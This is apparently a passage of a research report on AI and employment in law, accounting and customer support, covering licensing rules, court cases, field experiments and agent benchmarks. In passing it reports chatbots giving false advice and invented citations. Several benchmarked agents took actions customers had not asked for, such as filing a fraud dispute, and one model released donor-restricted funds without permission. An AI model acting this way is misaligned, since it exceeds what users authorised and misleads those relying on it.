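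*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) says that cheaper work raises demand for people only if customers respond strongly to the price and technology is a poor substitute for human labour. The paper measures the second condition by the elasticity of substitution, which is higher the more easily firms can replace people with software, and uses 0.5 and 5 as example values. In a standard model of this kind with fixed wages, cheaper AI adds jobs only if the price elasticity of demand exceeds the elasticity of substitution. Many services would meet that condition if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, but if it were 5, the only one of Bessen's historical estimates high enough would be the one for cars in 1910.

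Bessen accepted this point in 2019, writing that demand no longer affects employment once machines replace people completely, and he limited his argument to the next ten or twenty years. He thought complete replacement unlikely in that time because it had been so rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But he also relied on the limits of the AI of his day, which he said "fails miserably" at some tasks that people perform. That is much less true of AI systems in 2026.

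*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) presents evidence of firms substituting AI for paid labour, but notes that total demand for labour could still rise if companies need enough people to deploy and maintain the systems. Those jobs would mostly go to people with different skills. Extra demand for services helps customer support representatives, bookkeepers and paralegals only if each new case still needs some of their time.

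## The case that a person must stay responsible

An employer can replace people with software only where the law allows it. Courts do not accept briefs from unlicensed representatives, and a company whose shares trade on a US exchange needs an outside auditor to sign off on its accounts. People who argue that a person must stay responsible can concede that AI does the work as well as anyone, because they say somebody must still answer for it, and a program cannot lose a licence or go to prison.

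If a person must stay responsible for the work, better AI does not threaten these jobs, because their protection does not depend on what AI can do. But some of the five occupations are much better protected than others.

### Legal advice and court filings

US states forbid people to practise law without a licence. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites an 1841 case in which the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent. The court said the licensing rule protected clients from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". A 1917 Illinois law also bans corporations from providing legal services. People may represent themselves, but an unlicensed friend who gives them legal counsel breaks the law.

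Many people now ask a chatbot instead of a friend. Kalish cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in over 18 percent of filings by people without a lawyer. A federal court in Chicago is considering whether the ban applies to the company behind ChatGPT. The insurer Nippon Life says that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with it in January 2024 and later asked ChatGPT whether her lawyer had "gaslit" her by telling her she could not reopen the case. The chatbot's reply was that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and, according to Nippon, used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings, one of which contained an invented citation.

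Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026 for practising law without a licence, among other things, seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI hit with lawsuit claiming ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer*. In May OpenAI asked the judge to end the case, arguing that Nippon should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT, as Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports. OpenAI also says ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. Nippon replies that the company is responsible for its tool. The case was still pending in October.

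A ruling that OpenAI practised law might lead AI companies to make their chatbots refuse requests for legal help. Some of the people turned away would then hire a lawyer, but many could not afford one. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the case is really about product liability, because OpenAI built a system with no mechanism to stop it from going beyond legal information into legal practice. A ruling on that basis could make OpenAI pay for the harm without requiring a lawyer to take part in any conversation. A win for OpenAI would leave much unsettled, because Nippon relied on the older Illinois law and not on the 1917 ban on corporations practising law, which Kalish considers the obvious fit.

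Lawyers who use AI remain responsible for the result. The American Bar Association's model rules require lawyers to supervise the people who assist them, and in 2024 its ethics committee applied the duties of competence and supervision to generative AI. Judges had already begun to punish lawyers who did not check AI output. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, then stood by them when the court asked about them. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, partly for failing as gatekeepers, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions in which courts found or implied that someone had relied on invented material.

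Penalties have since become much heavier in some cases. A New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations, after the judge had already ended the case as a sanction (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing his clients in an insurance dispute (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).

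Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had found 2,334 such cases by November 2026. They involve both lawyers and people who represented themselves. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and Charlotin gives most of the credit to better AI. He does not think there are many cases, all things considered.

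Lawyers must check for errors however rare they are, because citing one invented case can be enough to bring a fine. But a lawyer who rarely finds an error will probably spend less time checking, so she can sign more briefs in a day. The duty to check means a firm still needs lawyers, but it doesn't determine how many.

Clients may also have a legal reason to prefer a lawyer, whatever the quality of the advice. A federal court in New York has ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged, according to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026). Privilege normally stops the other side in a lawsuit from reading what a client told her lawyer.

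### Audits and tax returns

In accounting, the law protects auditors' jobs much more than any others. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, only an accounting firm registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, may audit a public company. The Board's standards make one partner responsible for each audit and for supervising the staff who work on it. A company cannot avoid this by buying better software, because investors want an opinion from an outsider who has something to lose. But most private American companies have no general legal duty to be audited, although a bank may ask for an audit before it lends.

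Tax preparation has much weaker protection. A paid preparer must sign the return and have an identification number from the Internal Revenue Service, but federal law does not require an examination or a licence. The IRS tried to introduce a test, but an appeals court ruled in 2014 that it lacked the power. A few states have their own rules. Taxpayers who prepare their own returns with software sign as the responsible person. Accountants have a stronger position when the IRS disputes a return, because only certified public accountants, lawyers and agents enrolled with the IRS have full rights to represent any taxpayer before it.

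Bookkeeping clerks, who hold about 1.5 million jobs, have no comparable protection. The person who must answer for a company's books is normally the owner or the finance director, who can rely on software as easily as on a clerk.

### The right to reach a person

Few customer support representatives need a licence, so their protection has to come from companies' liability for mistakes or from customers' rights.

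The best-known liability case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied for the reduction and did not get it.

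In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of Air Canada's own website, and added that customers should not have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and Business Law Today points out that its decision is not a court ruling.

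The decision makes the company responsible for its AI agent but does not require it to employ anybody. The company can treat the occasional award as a cost of using AI. The award was about US$600. In the pooled queue described earlier, AI costs $2 a case and a representative $8.20, so the savings from about 100 cases would cover the award. Liability would make people cheaper only if AI caused such an award in at least one more case per hundred than people do. That is unlikely, because few customers would spend 15 months pursuing a refund, as Moffatt did.

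Consumer law can protect jobs more directly. Spain's Law 10/2025 (BOE, 2025) forbids companies to rely on automated answering alone. Customers dealing with a chatbot must be able to ask for a person at any point, and companies must respond to 95 percent of those requests within three minutes on average. A dissatisfied customer can then ask for a supervisor. The law covers large companies in general and providers of basic services such as electricity, water and transport, though separate rules take priority for banks and telecoms.

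Companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to Monlex (2026), so it is too early to see any effect on employment. The Erlang C formula gives a rough estimate, if the rule means that 95 percent of requests get an answer within three minutes. In the earlier example, AI settled 80 percent of calls and six an hour reached people. The company needed three seats, or 18 people, to meet its own target. Those three seats also just meet the Spanish standard, so the law would add no jobs at that company.

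Suppose AI improves until only one customer an hour asks for a person. With one person on duty, the company would answer 87 percent of these requests in time, which is not enough, so it would need two. Keeping two people on duty around the clock would take a staff of 12 to handle ten minutes of conversation an hour.

The law ties customer service hours to business hours, so not every company has to offer service around the clock. For online sellers, business hours are the hours when customers can buy, which for many shops include the whole night. Providers of continuous basic services must take reports of outages at any hour. Companies have five days to answer complaints about wrong charges, so they can leave the investigation to the day shift.

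Under the language rules, customers can complain in Spanish or, in regions with a second official language such as Catalan or Basque, in that language, and the company must reply in the language they used. The rules give no right to a reply in other languages, such as Portuguese. Staff who serve customers in person or by phone must have training in the regional languages, which may limit how far companies can rely on live translation. Companies could therefore keep more jobs per call in small Basque or Galician queues than in the large Spanish one.

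Those jobs need not be in Spain. The law applies wherever the call centre is and whoever runs it, so representatives in Colombia could take the calls in Spanish. The same 12 people at an outsourced call centre could also take calls for several companies, which would spread the cost.

Elsewhere the rights are narrower or exist only as proposals. Since June 2026, EU rules on financial contracts sold at a distance have let consumers ask for a person if the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool, though mainly before they sign. In the United States, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would make companies disclose their use of AI and transfer customers on request to a person in the United States. That transfer rule would protect American representatives better than Spain's law protects Spanish ones.

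### How many jobs a signature protects

A rule that a licensed person must sign protects the signer's job, but not necessarily the jobs of the people who prepared the file. Suppose an accounting firm handles 3,200 tax returns a year. Each return takes four hours to prepare and half an hour for a partner to review, and everyone works 1,600 hours a year, so the firm needs eight preparers and one partner. If AI prepares the returns and the partner still spends half an hour reviewing each one, the firm still needs her but no longer needs the eight preparers.

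The reviewer might need longer, because she can no longer ask a colleague how he arrived at a figure. At an hour per return, the firm needs two reviewers, and at two hours it needs four. To keep all nine people busy, a review would have to take four and a half hours, as long as preparing and reviewing the return took before. The number of jobs therefore depends on how long a proper check takes, and most rules that require a signature do not set a minimum time for the check.

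Some law firms are already organised this way. *European AI-first law firm aims to become English ABS* (Hilborne, 2026) describes a firm whose AI agents do most of the preparation for its legal work. The firm plans to apply for an English licence in 2027. Another new firm that relies heavily on AI served more than 150 clients in its first six months, according to *AI-native startup looking to "redesign how a law firm works"* (Rose, 2026).

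Licensing gives firms one reason to keep some junior staff. To become a certified public accountant, a candidate usually needs at least a year of supervised experience and must pass an exam. If nobody hires beginners, the profession will eventually run out of people licensed to sign. But each firm can hope that its competitors will do the training, so the requirement only weakly protects any particular junior job.

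### When regulators change the rules

In England, anyone may give general legal advice, because the law reserves only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people. Rose (2026) reports in *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* that a recent British government statement on AI and human rights praised four companies that use AI to widen access to justice, and that three of them are unregulated. One of the three, Contend, explains people's legal rights and helps them prepare documents.

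The rules for reserved work are also loosening. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) approved Garfield.Law, the first law firm in England and Wales to provide its services purely through AI. Garfield takes businesses through small claims cases for debts of up to £10,000, and other law firms can offer it under their own names (Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*).

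Under the SRA's limits, the system cannot propose case law, where hallucinations are a high risk, and needs the client's approval before each step. The firm must carry insurance, and named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces.

The named solicitors at Garfield, an AI law firm, satisfy the demand for a responsible person with very little human work per case. Garfield charges £2 a letter, according to New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025). If a solicitor's time costs £200 an hour, £2 pays for 36 seconds, which is too short to read every letter closely. The solicitors can answer for the system as a whole, much as a manufacturer answers for a product. Garfield may not take much work from other lawyers, though, since many small businesses would not pay a lawyer to chase a debt of a few hundred pounds.

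A second firm that the SRA approved, Lawfairy, sends work to lawyers. For £149 it tells people which British visa they can apply for, using fixed rules instead of generative AI to reach its conclusions. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) describes its first completed consumer case, that of a Swiss man who had discovered that his adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. Lawfairy identified the right one and referred him to a solicitor, who got the corrected application approved. This is the firm's own account of one case, so it is little evidence of how many customers go on to hire a lawyer.

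American states have moved more cautiously. Arizona has let non-lawyers own law firms since 2021, which makes it easier for technology companies to invest in them. In 2020 Utah opened a programme that lets approved businesses offer legal services its ordinary rules would forbid, under an office created to supervise them.

Lawmakers can tighten rules as well as loosen them, as Spain did. A bill in New York would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. A ban on posing as a lawyer might still let a chatbot draft the same contract, as long as it tells the user that it isn't a lawyer.

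## How well AI handles customer support

Few customer support representatives have a licence that protects their jobs, so their job security depends a lot on how well AI does the work, both when it advises them and when it answers customers alone.

### AI that advises a representative

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 representatives who gave technical support by chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small US businesses that asked about matters such as payroll. The company's AI vendor had trained a GPT language model on past conversations and marked which ones came from the best performers. The tool showed representatives, but not customers, suggested replies and links to technical documents. On average, representatives followed 38 percent of its suggestions.

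Colleagues on the same team got the tool at different times, because each person first needed a three-hour training session and only two people ran the sessions. The economists compared how each representative's results changed after she got the tool with how results changed over the same months for people who didn't yet have it. Managers chose who went first, so the evidence is weaker than if the order had been random, but a small pilot with random selection produced similar gains.

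Representatives with the tool resolved 15 percent more issues per hour, about 2.3 instead of 2. Their average chat, previously 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes shorter, and they handled more chats at the same time. Customer satisfaction and the share of issues resolved, which was 82 percent beforehand, hardly changed.

The least skilled and newest workers gained the most. With the tool, the least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more issues per hour, and newcomers did as well after two months as newcomers without it did after more than six. The most skilled fifth didn't get faster overall, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. This is probably because the tool passed the best performers' habits on to everyone else. The best performers had little to learn from it, and may have accepted adequate suggestions when they would otherwise have written better replies.

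The representatives' English became more fluent, especially in the Philippines. Customers were more polite, and requests to speak to a manager, which came up in about 6 percent of chats, fell by almost a quarter. Some of the improvement seems to have come from learning, because representatives who had used the tool for a few months worked faster than before even when the tool was out of service.

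Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the company could have handled the same number of issues with 12 percent fewer hours of work. But the company introduced the tool mainly between autumn 2020 and winter 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The study is good evidence that even early models could help people, but it provides very little evidence of what a current model can do alone.

A later experiment found much smaller gains. In early 2024 the Chinese online retailer Alibaba gave an AI assistant to a random half of 5,940 fairly new representatives. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that access shortened chats by 1.1 percent and raised customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. One reason is that representatives used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. The chats also lasted only about eight minutes, and the assistant helped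 mainly at the start, when the representative works out what is wrong. At the software company, that stage took up much of a 40-minute conversation.

Alibaba also checked whether customers came back with the same problem within three days. About 38 percent did, and the assistant made no measurable difference. The best representatives again did worse with AI. Their ratings fell and more of their customers came back, apparently because they spent longer in other chats before returning to each customer.

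### AI that answers alone

In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent that talks to customers directly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomized experiment, which included 647 representatives and about 680,000 chats. The agent could attempt only standard problems, which made up about 6 percent of the chats. A representative supervised each attempt and could take over, and a separate program escalated the chat if it detected trouble.

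Chats that the AI agent was allowed to attempt were 17 percent shorter than in the group without it. Customers were no more likely to come back within seven days, but they rated these chats 0.41 points lower. Representatives with AI gave more attention to their other chats, where ratings rose by 0.09 points. Across all chats, the average rating didn't change measurably.

The AI agent finished only 35 percent of its chats without human help. The table compares each kind of chat with similar chats that people handled from start to finish.

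| What happened | Share of AI chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Problem was beyond the AI | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Representative chose to step in | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Program detected a frustrated customer | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |

When the AI agent had reached the limit of its abilities, a representative could rescue the chat, though this took some extra time. Representatives mostly couldn't rescue a chat once the customer was angry. They also tried less hard in those chats, replying more slowly and offering fewer solutions. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, attributes the reduced effort to learned helplessness, the belief that effort will make no difference, according to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in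 the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*.

The last row probably exaggerates the damage. The researchers matched chats by features such as the topic and the customer's history, but they couldn't tell which customers would have become angry with a human agent too. The chats that the AI finished alone were presumably easier than most, which makes it look faster than it is. The AI is also more than two years old.

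### What counts as resolved

Alibaba's AI agent resolved 35 percent of the chats it attempted, which is how a resolution rate is usually defined, but it attempted so few that it resolved only about 2 percent of all chats. A company can therefore report a high resolution rate by giving its AI agent only easy requests, such as password resets.

The resolution rate also depends on how the company counts customers who give up. Suppose 1,000 people write to an AI agent. It solves 500 problems and passes 200 people to representatives, and the other 300 give up. If the company counts every chat without an escalation as resolved, the rate is 80 percent, although the agent solved only half the problems. If 100 of those who gave up phone the next day, the company may record their calls as new cases, which leaves the rate unchanged. Hiding the button that connects customers to a representative would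 raise the rate further, because fewer chats would be escalated.

Some vendors count a customer's silence as a resolution. SparrowDesk, which sells support software, records an "assumed resolution" when a customer leaves without replying and stays silent for 24 hours, and it bills for it like any other resolution. Zendesk warns that some platforms count abandoned chats as resolved. It has an interest in criticising its competitors, but its own 72-hour rule is stricter.

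Customers report a much lower success rate than the 80 to 90 percent that Zendesk's chief executive gives for his most advanced clients. In a survey by Ada, which also sells AI agents, 24 percent of consumers said AI alone had fully resolved their most recent issue. The figures are not directly comparable, since some of those consumers may never have dealt with an AI agent.

People don't resolve every issue either. Microsoft (2026) puts the industry average for resolution at first contact at around 70 to 75 percent, so an AI agent that actually resolved three quarters of an ordinary mix of cases would be about as good as an average call centre. The fairest test is to give similar cases to AI and to people and count how many customers come back through any channel, which is roughly what Alibaba did.

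### Tests with simulated customers

Companies' figures are hard to compare, so researchers also test AI agents on invented cases. The best-known test is τ-bench (tau-bench), from Sierra, a company that sells AI agents. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), one language model plays a customer with a goal, such as moving a flight to an earlier time. The AI agent receives a company's rules, a database and tools for changing bookings or orders. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database is exactly as it should be. To pass, the agent must also have told the customer any facts the task requires, according to *Lost in Simulation* (2026).

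In 2024 the leading model, GPT-4o, succeeded on fewer than half the tasks. Current models do far better. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on a corrected Japanese version, and Claude Fable 5 scored 91 percent on airline tasks, 85 percent on retail and 99 percent on telecom. In the telecom tasks, the agent must guide the customer through repairs on her own phone. In 2025, when that test was new, models scored 18 to 25 points lower if they had to guide a customer than if they acted alone, according to *DuplexWorld* (2026).

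Some of the remaining failures come from flaws in the test. Yano and colleagues found that about 10 percent of the original airline and retail tasks were invalid, for instance because the instructions didn't specify which of several cards the customer wanted to use. The original scoring also excluded attempts in which the model repeatedly returned nothing. One small model scored 93 percent on airline tasks under that rule and 29 percent once empty replies counted as failures.

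The simulated customers make mistakes too. In the Japanese retail test, the open model GLM-5.2 failed 63 of 342 attempts. Another AI model reviewed the failures and attributed 36 to the simulated customer, 23 to the AI agent and four to the test. By that count, the agent was at fault in about 7 percent of attempts. Real customers also forget details and contradict themselves, but not necessarily in the same ways, and *Lost in Simulation* argues that simulated customers are unreliable substitutes for them.

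#### Why one success is not enough

A company gets the same request thousands of times, so its AI agent has to get it right every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task *k* times in a row. If the chance of success on task *i* is *p*ᵢ, attempts are independent and there are *m* tasks, then

$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i^{\,k}$$

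An agent with a 90 percent chance of succeeding at every task will complete the same task eight times in a row only 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸). An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth also scores 90 percent on a single attempt, but its score stays at 90 percent when each task must be completed eight times in a row.

Whether an AI agent's failures are predictable matters for jobs. If an agent fails on only one of ten kinds of case, a company can send that kind to a representative and leave the rest to the agent. If any case might go wrong, somebody has to check them all or the company has to accept the errors.

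Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a harder test set in banking, gives the agent 698 documents on bank products and internal procedures, and an average task requires information from about 19 of them. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 37.4 percent of tasks at the first attempt and on 20.6 percent four times in a row, a drop of nearly half. The second figure would have been about 2 percent if every task had been equally hard, and 37.4 percent if the agent's result on each task had never varied. The actual figure lies between these, so the agent failed more often on some tasks than on others, but its results also varied when it repeated the same task.

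Scores on this test are rising quickly. The best model scored 25.5 percent in March 2026, and Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent ranking, with 51.3 percent. In March, even agents that were given the relevant documents succeeded on only about 40 percent of tasks. Many did what the customer had asked and then did something she hadn't asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute when she only wanted a new card.

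#### Easy and hard cases

AI agents do best when the customer's request is clear, the records are complete and one rule determines the outcome, as with the duplicate charge described at the start of this report. They are also fairly good at routine work in business software. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test with 555 tasks, twelve of the sixteen models scored between 79 and 84 percent. The top model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cost about 3 cents per task, compared with the $1.50 to $2 that Zendesk charges per resolution.

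AI agents do worse when several policies interact or the order of the steps matters. Phone calls are harder than chat because the AI has to cope with interruptions, accents and background noise. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) includes all three in its spoken version of the test. *DuplexWorld* tests voice agents in six settings, and none succeeded on more than 67 percent of tasks in any setting.

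AI agents also struggle with emotional customers. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) measures how often agents complete the same task three times in a row with such customers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a fairly cheap model, did so on 32 percent of tasks on average, and on only 17 percent of telecom tasks.

AI that advises a human representative has similar trouble. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 representatives and over 250,000 conversations. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, AI suggestions sped up replies and improved customers' mood in some chats, but worked poorly when the company had already let the customer down.

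### Do customers dislike AI?

Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers about AI in customer service, and 87 percent said that access to a person was essential. Gartner also found that only 7 percent had used a company's chatbot or digital assistant the last time they needed help, although 49 percent said they would have been willing to. Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) found that nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it.

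But Gartner found that the same customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside tool such as ChatGPT for their problem as the company's own chatbot. This suggests that those who used outside tools didn't object to AI itself. Half of those surveyed said that AI made customer service easier. People unwilling to use it most often said that the option of switching to a person might change their minds. In Ada's survey, 59 percent preferred an instant AI answer to waiting for a person, if it solved the problem.

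Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, cites a 2019 study of loan renewals in which a chatbot sold as well as proficient workers when customers didn't know it was a chatbot. When the company told customers before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent. The chatbot was the same in both cases, so the drop came from customers' objection to dealing with a machine.

That was before modern language models, and the reaction may have weakened since. In 2026 Tannenbaum's company tested its sales agent on 20 shopping and other commercial websites, with a message identifying it as AI. Of the visitors who chatted with it, 11.26 percent went on to buy, book or make a serious enquiry, compared with 11.20 percent of those who chatted with the sites' staff. However, the company sells the agent, and the comparison leaves out anyone who disliked AI enough to close the window without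 typing. Shoppers also have a happier reason to chat than customers chasing a missing refund, so the result may not apply to customer support.

Alibaba's results suggest that customers care about how an AI agent communicates as well as what it answers. When the agent finished a chat alone, customers were no more likely to come back than if they had dealt with a person, but they rated it 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rating to the way the AI communicated. However, some customers may have not come back because they gave up, so the return rate may not show that the AI solved problems as well as a person.

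Customers seem to object mainly to getting no answer and having no way to reach a person. A company can fix both, but only 27 percent of customers told Gartner they would try a chatbot again after a negative experience. Suppose an AI agent settles 80 of 100 cases, and the 20 customers it fails behave as the survey suggests. The next time all 100 need help, about 15 of those 20 will insist on a person from the start. If the agent fails a fifth of the remaining 85, another 17 will need a person too, so representatives will handle about 32 cases instead of 20, even though the AI performs no worse than before.

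## How well AI keeps accounts, prepares tax returns and audits

Accounting errors can do more damage than customer support errors before anyone corrects them. A business owner may not learn for months that software has posted a payment to the wrong account, while a customer whose problem goes unsolved can insist on a person next time.

### A month's books, step by step

Suppose a small furniture maker closes its books for March. Closing means completing and checking the month's records, after which nobody should change them.

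Accounting software first imports the month's bank and card transactions, which takes no AI. Suppliers' invoices are harder because many arrive as scans or photographs, so a model has to read the name, date and amount off each page.

Every transaction then needs an account, such as rent, advertising or equipment. The model proposes one, based largely on past entries for the same supplier, and some products add a confidence score. The bank record of a $900 payment to a tool shop looks the same whether the company paid for a repair, which is an expense that month, or a new saw, which is an asset whose cost the company spreads over several years.

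Next, the bookkeeper reconciles the ledger with the bank statement. Often the amounts match, but one deposit may cover three invoices minus a card fee. AI can propose which invoices a deposit covers and list whatever it could not match.

Companies record some costs before the bill arrives. If a workshop uses electricity in March but gets the bill in April, the company records an estimate, called an accrual, in its March accounts. AI can calculate the accrual from earlier bills, but the figure will be too low if the workshop ran a second shift in March and nobody entered that in the software.

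To review the March accounts, software compares them with February's and with the budget, flags unusual figures and may draft explanations. Ordinary software then totals the accounts for the financial statements, and a model can write a commentary for the owner. Large companies can use separate AI agents for many of these steps. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists agents that calculate accruals, match invoices between companies in the same group, settle differences between goods received and goods billed, and review ledger balances.

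### Accountants who use AI

The main study of accountants working with AI is *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. It combines a survey of 277 accountants with ledger records from 79 small and medium-sized companies, and the two sources support different claims.

The survey ran in November 2024 and March 2025. Accountants who used generative AI supported 55 percent more clients a week than those who did not. Heavy users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry and more on talking to clients and checking work. This freed about 3.5 hours in a 40-hour week, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes the paper at length. Users also logged more billable hours, according to CFO Dive.

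CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) notes that AI users did not have significantly more unique clients overall, so the 55 percent figure doesn't show that a firm could manage with far fewer accountants. An accountant with 20 clients who used to work on ten of them in a typical week might now work on 15 or 16. She would have the same number of clients, but they would hear from her more often.

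The ledger records came from a company that makes AI accounting software and covered hundreds of thousands of transactions. Accountants who used AI closed the month 7.5 days sooner. The average close took 21.6 days, so this amounts to a fall to 14.1 days, or 35 percent, according to the blog post. These are calendar days rather than hours of work, so they include time spent waiting, which can last a week if one supplier has not sent an invoice.

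AI users' ledgers were also 12 percent more detailed, measured by the number of different accounts in use. An owner learns more from separate figures for bonuses and benefits than from one payroll total. But the count would also rise if the software mistakenly split one supplier's bills across three accounts. Neither the faster close nor the extra detail shows that the entries were correct.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of these gains. The researchers' partner sells the software, and nearly all the accountants surveyed used it, including nine who worked for a partner firm. Only about 10 percent of respondents used AI daily, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. Most importantly, accountants and firms chose whether to use AI. A well-run firm may adopt new software early and also close its books early, without one causing the other.

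A randomized trial would deal with that last problem. Choi and Xie (2024) planned to answer their questions with one in *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, the project's first public registration. The April 2025 version relies on the partner's records for much of the evidence and adds a separate experiment, which would randomly assign 50 accountants to work with AI and 50 to work without it. That version lists the trial as "in development" and gives no results. In a pilot, participants randomly given AI classified transactions faster and more accurately. This makes it more likely that AI helps with classification, but it does not confirm the 55 percent or 7.5-day figures.

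Experienced accountants gained more from AI than junior ones, whereas in customer support the newest workers gained most. The experienced accountants used AI more for sorting transactions and less for accruals, and they stepped in more often when the software's confidence was low. Murray reports that junior staff were more likely to accept a doubtful suggestion unchanged. A support tool can make up for inexperience by passing on the best performers' replies, but an accountant needs some experience to notice that a plausible entry is wrong.

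### How errors build up

Suppose AI posts 1,000 entries a month and gets 99 percent of them right. It makes ten errors in January. If nobody finds the errors, the ledger contains 20 by the end of February and 120 by the end of December.

Reconciling the ledger with the bank statement will catch some of the software's errors, such as a missed payment, because the two won't match. But if the software records an advertising bill as a travel expense, the bank balance is still right and the books still balance, so only someone who looks at the entry itself will notice.

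Let *n* be the number of new errors each month and *c* the share of all outstanding errors that a monthly review finds and corrects. The number left after month *t* is

$$E_t=(1-c)(E_{t-1}+n)$$

and over time it settles at *n*(1 − *c*)/*c*. With ten new errors a month, a reviewer who finds half of them each time keeps the total at about ten. One who finds a fifth lets it rise towards 40. If the AI improves to 99.9 percent, only one new error arrives each month, but if the reviewer then relaxes and finds only a tenth, the total still climbs to nine. Nearly all the benefit of the better AI is gone.

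The calculation treats errors as independent, but in a ledger they often aren't. Software that looks at past entries for the same supplier will find January's mistake and repeat it in February. If half of each month's ten new errors involve a supplier who bills monthly, and each repeats every month through December, the year ends with 450 wrong entries instead of 120. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI agents in general. A small early mistake stays in the material the agent works from, later steps rely on it, and the final output can be consistent but wrong.

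In 2025, Penrose Labs, a New York research group, tested how well AI models could keep a real business's accounts. Its AccountingBench had models close the books for one year of a software company's finances and compared their work with a certified public accountant's. The models' errors built up over successive months. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* cited the result as a sign that language models are unsuited to accounting, but the models tested are now more than a year old.

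### AI that keeps the books alone

Newer models still make many mistakes on hard bookkeeping. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 160 tasks from the month-end close of ten invented companies. Accounting experts wrote the tasks and a checklist for each, with about 14 points on average. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4 percent of the points. Every model had eight attempts at each task, and none got more than 2.6 percent of the tasks fully right all eight times. On 93 of the 160 tasks, no model got everything right in any attempt.

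Fable 5 scored 59 percent on reconciliation and 51 percent on schedules and accruals, the hardest category for nearly every model. The best models usually found the right documents and then drew the wrong conclusion from them. In one task, a charity held $15,000 that it could release only with the donor's written permission. Fable 5 treated a report by the charity's own programme director as that permission and released the money.

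In another task, a law firm had recorded $23,500 in fees for outside lawyers as an ordinary expense. Under the firm's rules, this was money advanced on a client's behalf and belonged in a separate account. Muse Spark 1.1 never opened the document containing that rule. It compared the separate account with the supporting ledger, found a balance of zero in both, and concluded that the account needed no correction.

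These scores probably understate how well AI can do an ordinary month's work. Benchek and colleagues chose companies whose tasks had proved difficult for three leading models. They also left out tasks in which the agent could ask a question, whereas an accountant unsure about the donor's permission could have phoned somebody.

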